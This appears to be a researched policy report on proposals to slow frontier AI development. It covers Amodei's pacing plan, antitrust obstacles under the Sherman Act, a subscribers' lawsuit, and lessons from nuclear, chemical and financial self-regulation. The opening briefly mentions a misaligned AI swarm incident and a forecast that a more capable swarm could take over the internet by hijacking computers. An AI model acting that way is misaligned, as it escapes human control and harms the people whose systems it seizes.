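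The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

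His plan, which does not involve halting training, begins with embedded evaluators. These outsiders, such as the research organisation METR, would work inside each company with much the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

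Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and some were at work by November. Amodei conceded that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably, but NVIDIA's Jensen Huang disagreed. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

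On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
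| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training as well as release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety and security |

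Amodei wants the legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day period, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They could still set Anthropic back against its competitors, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

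Anthropic took these steps without any rival's agreement, so they raise little concern under competition (antitrust) law. The industry-wide limits in Amodei's September plan raise more concern.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove an agreement, which can be informal and unwritten. Similar behaviour is not enough if each company decided for itself.

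Courts have sometimes inferred an agreement from very little evidence. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients, asking them to insist on minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because each had joined the plan knowing that the chain had invited the others.

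The court must then decide how strictly to judge the agreement. Under the usual test, the rule of reason, plaintiffs must show that it harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices and normally those to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court condemns them without considering any justification.

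An agreed limit on output has much the same effect as an agreed price. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price of bread will rise even if they never discuss prices. An agreement to delay AI models would harm customers in a slightly different way, because they would pay the same subscription for a weaker model than competition would have given them.

Some agreements to limit output are not automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The Court still ruled against the NCAA, the college sports association that had set the limits. AI developers would find this exception hard to use, since each can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

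Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In its 1978 decision, the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more generous to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

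Governments can make agreements that competition law forbids companies to make. The members of OPEC, a group of oil-exporting states, openly agree on how much to produce. When an American union sued them under the Sherman Act, an appeals court refused in 1981 to judge the acts of foreign states. New START limited the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each deploy, and neither government had to justify the limits as good for consumers.

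A government can also order companies to slow down, and companies that follow the order are obeying the law rather than conspiring. Informal approval does not give them the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court restored the convictions of oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price, even though the companies said federal officials had known and approved. Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore be weak protection if the signatories' common standards came to include a common pace of development.

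### Three kinds of cooperation

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to tell each other when they find a jailbreak that also works on rivals' models. The legal risk is low because sharing this information makes each company's product safer and leaves each company free to decide what to release and when. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. The risk rises if the companies also discuss prices or launch dates. For example, a developer might tell a rival that it will delay its next model until March because of the jailbreak, which the rival does not need to know to fix its own model.

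A common testing standard is more doubtful, though courts normally apply the rule of reason to such standards. It helps customers compare models and leaves each company to decide what to do with its results. But companies can write a safety standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980 steel companies recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The companies argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and they won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against one of the steel companies.

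AI developers would have to worry about who votes on a test and whether it favours their own way of building models. The test would be harder to defend under competition law if all the developers promised not to release a model that failed it.

A shared cap on training carries the greatest legal risk. If four developers agreed that none would use more than a certain amount of computing power before July, a court could treat this as a plain limit on output, which is illegal whatever its purpose. Felstead examines several versions of a less rigid scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it, and the others would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. If each company chose voluntarily whether to pause, the legal risk would be low, but companies would have little reason to expect rivals to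 follow. A formal agreement would be the riskiest version legally. In a middle version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. New START relied on the same features, and its databases and inspections gave each government a reason to trust the other. Similar records from a pact between AI companies would be evidence against the companies in court. They could reduce their legal risk by keeping the pact vague, but that would also make cheating easier.

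### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, making subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

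The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, and the favourable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis the same day were the acceptance. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not hold off until it had an exemption from antitrust law. A day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, acknowledged several weeks of joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

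*Interstate Circuit* helps them because it shows that an open invitation and matching behaviour can be enough to establish an agreement. But the cinema chain's letter specified a price, which the distributors then enforced, while none of the replies to Amodei specified a date, a speed or a limit. Altman spoke of beginning "the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean joint safety standards. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has also required plaintiffs in such cases to state facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. The joint work Lehane described is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, though its value depends on what the companies discussed.

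The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026. Even a weak case is a deterrent, because damages under the Sherman Act are tripled. In a hypothetical example, if a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month, a year's damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million. Any one of the companies could be liable for the full amount.

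### Waiver, guidance or statute

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought companies could start on safety without a waiver. The positions are compatible because the law already leaves room for companies to share information about flaws and develop tests, but not to agree on a pace of development. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

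The request got a hostile reception in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and relief from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the effort "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

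Antitrust specialists were less hostile. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' answers to a question about competing developers that agree to slow or coordinate their releases. Most saw no need for a special exemption either, but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon cite many other social goals as excuses. A third preferred that the government regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

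Several of the experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would be useful for a testing standard, but it would reassure companies much less if they wanted to agree on the pace of AI development, because subscribers and state governments could still sue.

The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. The experts wanted guidance in mid-November, which suggests that the agencies had not yet provided it. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed new guidance under which agencies would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

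Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, they would not need to agree on anything among themselves. Amodei's November outline follows this approach, with a waiting period and thresholds set by law. Under such a statute, the government would set the limits instead of the companies setting them jointly. Bills now before Congress would do part of this.

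### Who sets the pace

Companies in the lead have an interest in a rule that slows everybody. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and about to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he would revise any that hindered the company. For example, a law requiring every developer to adopt Anthropic's testing practices would cost Anthropic little and its rivals much more.

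A pact could protect the leader's position even if everyone who signed it cared only about safety. Suppose the leader's latest training run used 100 units of computing power and a rival's used 40. If the leader doubles its computing power every year and the rival triples its own, the rival catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(100/40)}{\ln(3/2)} \approx 2.3\ \text{years}$$

If both agree to do no more than double each year, the leader keeps its full lead, because it will always have two and a half times as much as its rival. But if they agree to a shared ceiling, with nobody allowed to exceed 100 units until safety work has made enough progress, the rival catches up in less than a year.

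Anthropic's reply to the charge depends on this difference. In a post on X archived by The Code, someone speaking for the company said that its preferred version would slow the best models without constraining developers that were catching up, and so would hurt the leaders' business. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing by when developers may build AIs above a given capability level. This answers the objection about a common growth rate well, but the leaders could still press for a ceiling just above the level they had already reached. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would hurt the leaders' business.

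Outside evaluators would help show whether every company was keeping to the agreed pace, but Karpf doubts that they would be independent enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. The money to match Anthropic's salaries would probably come from Anthropic's investors, he argues, and evaluators who earned a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

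Karpf wrote ten weeks before Amodei's sequel, which answers part of this. Under the November outline, the law would require embedded evaluators, and the government or licensed testers could block a model. Evaluators would no longer need a company's permission, and elected legislators would set the pace. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access at any time. Congress would also need its own evidence on how long developers should wait, since the 60-to-90-day figure comes from the head of a company the rule would bind.

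## When industry self-regulation has worked

Companies in other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, with very different results. American nuclear utilities and chemical makers each set up a programme in the decade after an accident damaged their industry's reputation. Only the nuclear programme had much power to put pressure on badly run companies.

### Inspectors from rival plants

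In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They wanted to avoid stricter federal rules, and they knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Rees (1994) titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk, and he called the institute's success surprising.

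In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing the report. They also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

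The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests. The consultancy Stoneturn, summarising Rees, calls this "management by embarrassment".

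The utilities' mutual insurer also charged higher premiums to plants that INPO rated poorly. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and none ever tried.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, stood behind this system. According to INPO's account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO first lets a utility report its own violations, but must make sure the NRC learns of them if the utility does not report them. The best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems from late 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned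 it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

INPO's work is expensive. It has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, and it borrows hundreds more people for short visits. Its budget is more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear power plants became much more reliable after 1979. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, they ran at 63 per cent of capacity in the 1980s and 91 per cent around 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven per plant a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

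The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. About 100 reactors running for 45 years makes 4,500 reactor-years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk had always been one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years. The chance of none since 1979 would then be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{4500} \approx 0.41$$

So a clean record would have been quite likely even without any improvements. The chance of an accident as early as Three Mile Island, which happened after roughly 500 reactor-years, would have been about 10 per cent.

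Emergency shutdowns were common enough that chance cannot explain their decline, but factors other than INPO can. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that kept running. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors which took longer to license had fewer low-level incidents, which suggests that government scrutiny before opening mattered too. All the utilities joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. An INPO executive says utility teams deserve "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

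Peach Bottom is probably better evidence than the averages, because each step from the inspectors' reports to the executives' departure is on record. INPO's leaders also told the oil spill commission that they had persuaded companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Davis-Besse in Ohio is a counterexample. Workers there found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

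INPO keeps its grades from the public so that plant staff will talk frankly to inspectors. A 1985 review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants, and Stoneturn reports that this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether a body paid by utilities can judge them impartially. A regulator may also rely too heavily on such a body. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

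That risk is growing again. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC plans fewer inspections and cites the industry's own safety culture as a reason. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. INPO is talking to many other newcomers, but some see it as red tape designed for larger reactors.

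### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and over 100 management practices.

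The practices required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. A company had to have an "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but it chose how much and how fast. It graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

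King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could work without sanctions. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

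Pounds of pollution are a poor measure of harm, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry:

$$E = \sum_c w_c e_c \qquad RE = E - E^{*}$$

Here *e* is the pounds released of chemical *c*, and *w* is the weight given to that chemical. The weight is one divided by the spill size, in pounds, that triggers an emergency report, so one pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. *E\** is the expected total, and a positive *RE* means a plant is dirtier than its peers.

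Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test relies on little data, because it can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the program made its members worse is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it made them better. Toxicity-weighted emissions for the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association could truthfully have reported great progress among its members.

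Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. King and Lenox think membership worked partly as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful company from a careless one. They are cautious about their results because their models explained little of the variation between firms, and members may have improved in areas the emissions data do not cover, such as worker safety.

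By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification by an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

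A likely reason is that auditors certify a company's management system, while the company sets its own targets. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it does not compare members with other companies, so the figure does not show whether the programme made a difference.

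King and Lenox point to three advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It oversaw fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that competition law often stops a trade association from punishing its own members, so outsiders may have to impose penalties. There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear utilities, but they compete fiercely, and no agency licenses them.

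### Brokers and biologists

American stockbrokers have worked under a formal version of INPO's arrangement since the 1930s. A broker who deals with the public normally has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves those rules and hears appeals. It can also discipline FINRA, and in 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers who kept their trading margins artificially wide.

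From 2004, the SEC ran a looser, voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk. According to the National Commission, the SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market. The banks had plenty of expertise, but they had strong reasons to find their own risks acceptable.

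Biologists regulated themselves with much less formal organization. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year the National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into guidelines for research it funded, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant.

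Asilomar shows that competitors can pause without a treaty or a court, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The research depended on public grants, and there was almost nothing to sell. One of the letter's signatories co-founded Genentech, an early genetic engineering company, but not until 1976. The feared dangers never appeared, so nobody can say whether the pause prevented an accident.

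### Hall's four conditions

The political scientist Andy Hall, who helped design the board that can overrule Meta's decisions on users' posts, has applied lessons from such cases to AI. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* sets out his four conditions for credible self-regulation: independent assessment by experts, a real disadvantage to staying out, membership broad enough to prevent free-riding, and an outside backstop such as a regulator, insurer or court.

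INPO met all four conditions, though there is some doubt about its independence. Responsible Care had outside auditors after 2005 but still achieved no measurable improvement on average, which suggests that the first condition does little by itself. Hall warns against drawing strong conclusions from a handful of cases. He also notes that American nuclear power stagnated for decades while its safety record improved, and he does not want AI to stagnate in the same way.

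### Making a public promise enforceable

Hall thinks a backstop for AI already exists in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which gives the FTC power over deceptive promises. The law does not require a company to join a code, but a company that publicly joins one and then breaks it has misled its customers.

One proposed model for industry self-regulation is the Digital Advertising Alliance, whose members must publicly declare that they follow its privacy principles. The alliance has issued over 120 compliance actions, and the FTC has said that members who break the principles could face enforcement.

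The argument is weaker for AI safety. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Vague pledges rarely meet that test, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, and an announced change is not obviously deceptive.

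Violations are also harder to detect in AI. Anyone with a browser can check whether an advertiser offers a working opt-out, but a developer's failed safety test may never become public. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks that order, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to recover consumers' money. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5 if the FTC chooses not to, and the law cannot make anyone adopt a good standard.

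### The AI arrangements

No AI arrangement so far fully meets any of Hall's conditions. The ratings below treat each arrangement as a way of governing AI developers, which was not Glasswing's main purpose.

| Arrangement | Independent expert assessment | Cost of staying out | Broad membership | Outside backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | Absent | Absent | Partly met | Partly met |
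| Frontier Model Forum | Absent | Partly met | Partly met | Absent |
| Project Glasswing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| White House Accord | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

The accord comes closest to independent assessment because it calls for outside auditors. Hall gives Glasswing more credit, describing its partners as vetting the Mythos model, but they mainly used it to search their own software for flaws. Each of the six companies behind the accord will hire its own auditor. The nuclear industry also paid for INPO's inspectors, but all the utilities paid into one budget, so no single plant could dismiss an inspector who gave it a bad grade. The six companies could copy INPO by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

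A developer loses little by staying out. Forum members benefit somewhat from learning about one another's security flaws, and the accord's signatories may hope for the administration's goodwill. OpenAI responded to Glasswing with its own security programme. Hall suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to host uncertified models on their cloud services. That would hurt developers without certification, but all three companies also develop models, and a joint refusal to host a rival's product would invite an antitrust suit. Insurers would be a safer source of pressure if they were willing to cover the risks.

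The four AI efforts have broad membership only among American companies. Even there, xAI stayed out of the 2023 commitments and the Forum, Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord, and a single developer ran Glasswing. None of the four includes a Chinese company. By contrast, Chinese utilities now belong to the world association that nuclear operators set up alongside INPO after Chernobyl.

Section 5, with all its weaknesses, is the backstop for the 2023 commitments. The accord adds a government task force, but the task force has no published power to act on an auditor's findings, whereas the NRC had the power to close Peach Bottom. Tews (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, argues that industry should lead because threats change within hours. She cites Anthropic's decision in May to let Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators and the public, which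 no agency had ordered. But she also wants the government to set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes".

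## Why governance moved to fewer and private parties

No company was a party to the non-proliferation regime or to US-Soviet arms control, but six companies signed the White House Accord. Four explanations for the change come up repeatedly: small groups can agree on more, private companies own the technology, AI is hard to inspect, and governments now make fewer treaties of any kind. Each has some evidence, but most give reason to expect small groups of states rather than companies.

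### Small groups can agree on more

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines how many countries will keep an agreement that no court can enforce. Suppose ten countries could each refrain from a dangerous activity. A country that refrains loses 5 units of welfare, but each of the ten, including itself, gains 2. A country acting alone would lose 3 units overall, so it does not refrain.

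If *k* countries sign a treaty and restrain themselves together, each signatory's payoff is

$$2k - 5$$

With two signatories, each country's payoff is −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing, so two countries will not cooperate. With three, each country's payoff is 1. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0. Each of the three therefore prefers to stay.

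A fourth country gets 6 from the restraint of the other three without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, so it stays out. The size of the stable coalition is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 5/2, which rounds up to three members.

If all ten countries took part, each would get 15. They could try to hold the treaty together by threatening to abandon it if anyone left, but nobody would believe the threat, because after one departure the other nine would still get 13 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. Unlike simpler models, Barrett's requires that countries would want to carry out their threats when the time came.

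Keeping the cost at 5 and changing the benefit gives an unwelcome pattern:

| Benefit to each country from one country's restraint | Stable coalition, out of ten | Total gain if all ten took part | Total gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 70 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In this model, few countries join when there is a lot to gain, although nearly all join when there is almost nothing to gain. How small the group must be also depends on the problem, since even 200 countries are few enough for some problems and three are too many for others.

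The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made a related argument in 1996, which Barrett quotes. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties even though treaties rarely punish violations, and took this as a sign that punishment is unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states are "avoiding deep cooperation", meaning treaties that would greatly change how they behave. Similarly, almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, whether or not the police enforced it.

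The trade-off between breadth and depth fits the nuclear regimes fairly well. Most NPT members had no weapons programme to give up, so joining required little of them, whereas the treaties that made governments destroy thousands of missiles had two main parties. The NPT also offers its members benefits. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because "they're in it for the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and power plants.

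Barrett's model leaves out rewards that only members receive, because it assumes that outsiders benefit from restraint as much as members do. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and nearly every country joined. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to cooperation can at best turn the problem into one of coordination, in which a country will join if it expects enough others to join.

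The best objection to the model is that its pessimism about coalition size depends on how the cost of restraint rises. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that a stable coalition never has more than three members if benefits rise in proportion to total restraint and each extra unit of restraint costs more than the last by a margin that never shrinks. Without that assumption about costs, a stable coalition can be any size, even when the potential gains are large. Nobody has measured how these costs rise for AI developers, so the figure of three is only an illustration.

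Treating countries as if they were all the same size is another simplification. Kolstad (2014) finds that a country's size does not change its incentive to join, but that a coalition of large countries achieves more than a coalition of small ones. That helps explain why two states could do so much about nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also think arms control was easier during the Cold War because there were two main sides. They expect arms control for military AI to need more parties than it did for missiles, because so many countries can build the technology.

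Even if small groups do agree on more, that does not explain the order of events. Broad and narrow nuclear agreements coexisted for decades because they required different things of their members. The chip controls do not fit the model either, since the US imposed them on others without needing their agreement.

The model also applies equally to states and companies, and Barrett points out that companies have one advantage. Where the law allows them to cooperate, they can sign a contract and enforce it in court, so their agreement does not have to enforce itself. The companies behind the White House Accord instead accepted a document with no legal force, whose commitments included several things they were already doing. Downs and his co-authors would expect such an agreement from a much larger group.

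### The technology is in private hands

Early nuclear technology belonged to governments. In 1946 the US Congress made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. DuPont and Union Carbide had run some of the wartime plants, but only as contractors. A 1954 law let companies own reactors under a government licence, but they could not own the fuel until 1964. In the Soviet Union the state owned all nuclear technology. When Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on missiles and warheads, each government was promising to limit weapons it owned.

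AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has been developed mainly by companies. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The count is three years old and doesn't measure how capable each model was, but all the leading American developers in 2026 are still companies.

Companies own most of the important hardware too. Belfield estimates that a basic register of the most advanced AI chips would need reports from only six firms: NVIDIA, which designs the chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which use them in huge numbers. That list already looks too short, because Musk's companies have since built some of the world's largest data centres.

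The expense keeps most other organizations from training the largest AI models. Belfield projects that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. The investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, more than universities and start-ups could afford, though the richest governments could.

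Klyman and Piliero estimate that the US and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power. That share is smaller than the superpowers' 95 per cent of nuclear warheads, but an agreement between the two governments could still cover most of the hardware. Private ownership alone therefore does not prevent states from governing the technology.

Companies that own frontier models have knowledge that officials lack. They learn what their models can do before anyone else does, they employ most of the people who can test them, and a regulator without its own frontier model has to ask for access. A government that wants rules quickly therefore has good reason to involve the companies in making them.

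But companies that own a dangerous technology have rarely had the right to set the rules for it. The NRC licenses private reactors, and the Commerce Department controls private chip designers' exports. Klyman and Piliero note that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. They suggest that similar responsibility for AI would push governments to control their own developers.

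Governments could also share ownership. Belfield proposes that the US, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together, starting with a pilot project that would later absorb their separate efforts. Belfield argues that such a partnership might be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or country, since more parties would have a say. But it would also concentrate the technology further, and companies that have spent billions on their own data centres would presumably want a high price for joining.

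### Whether inspectors could check AI

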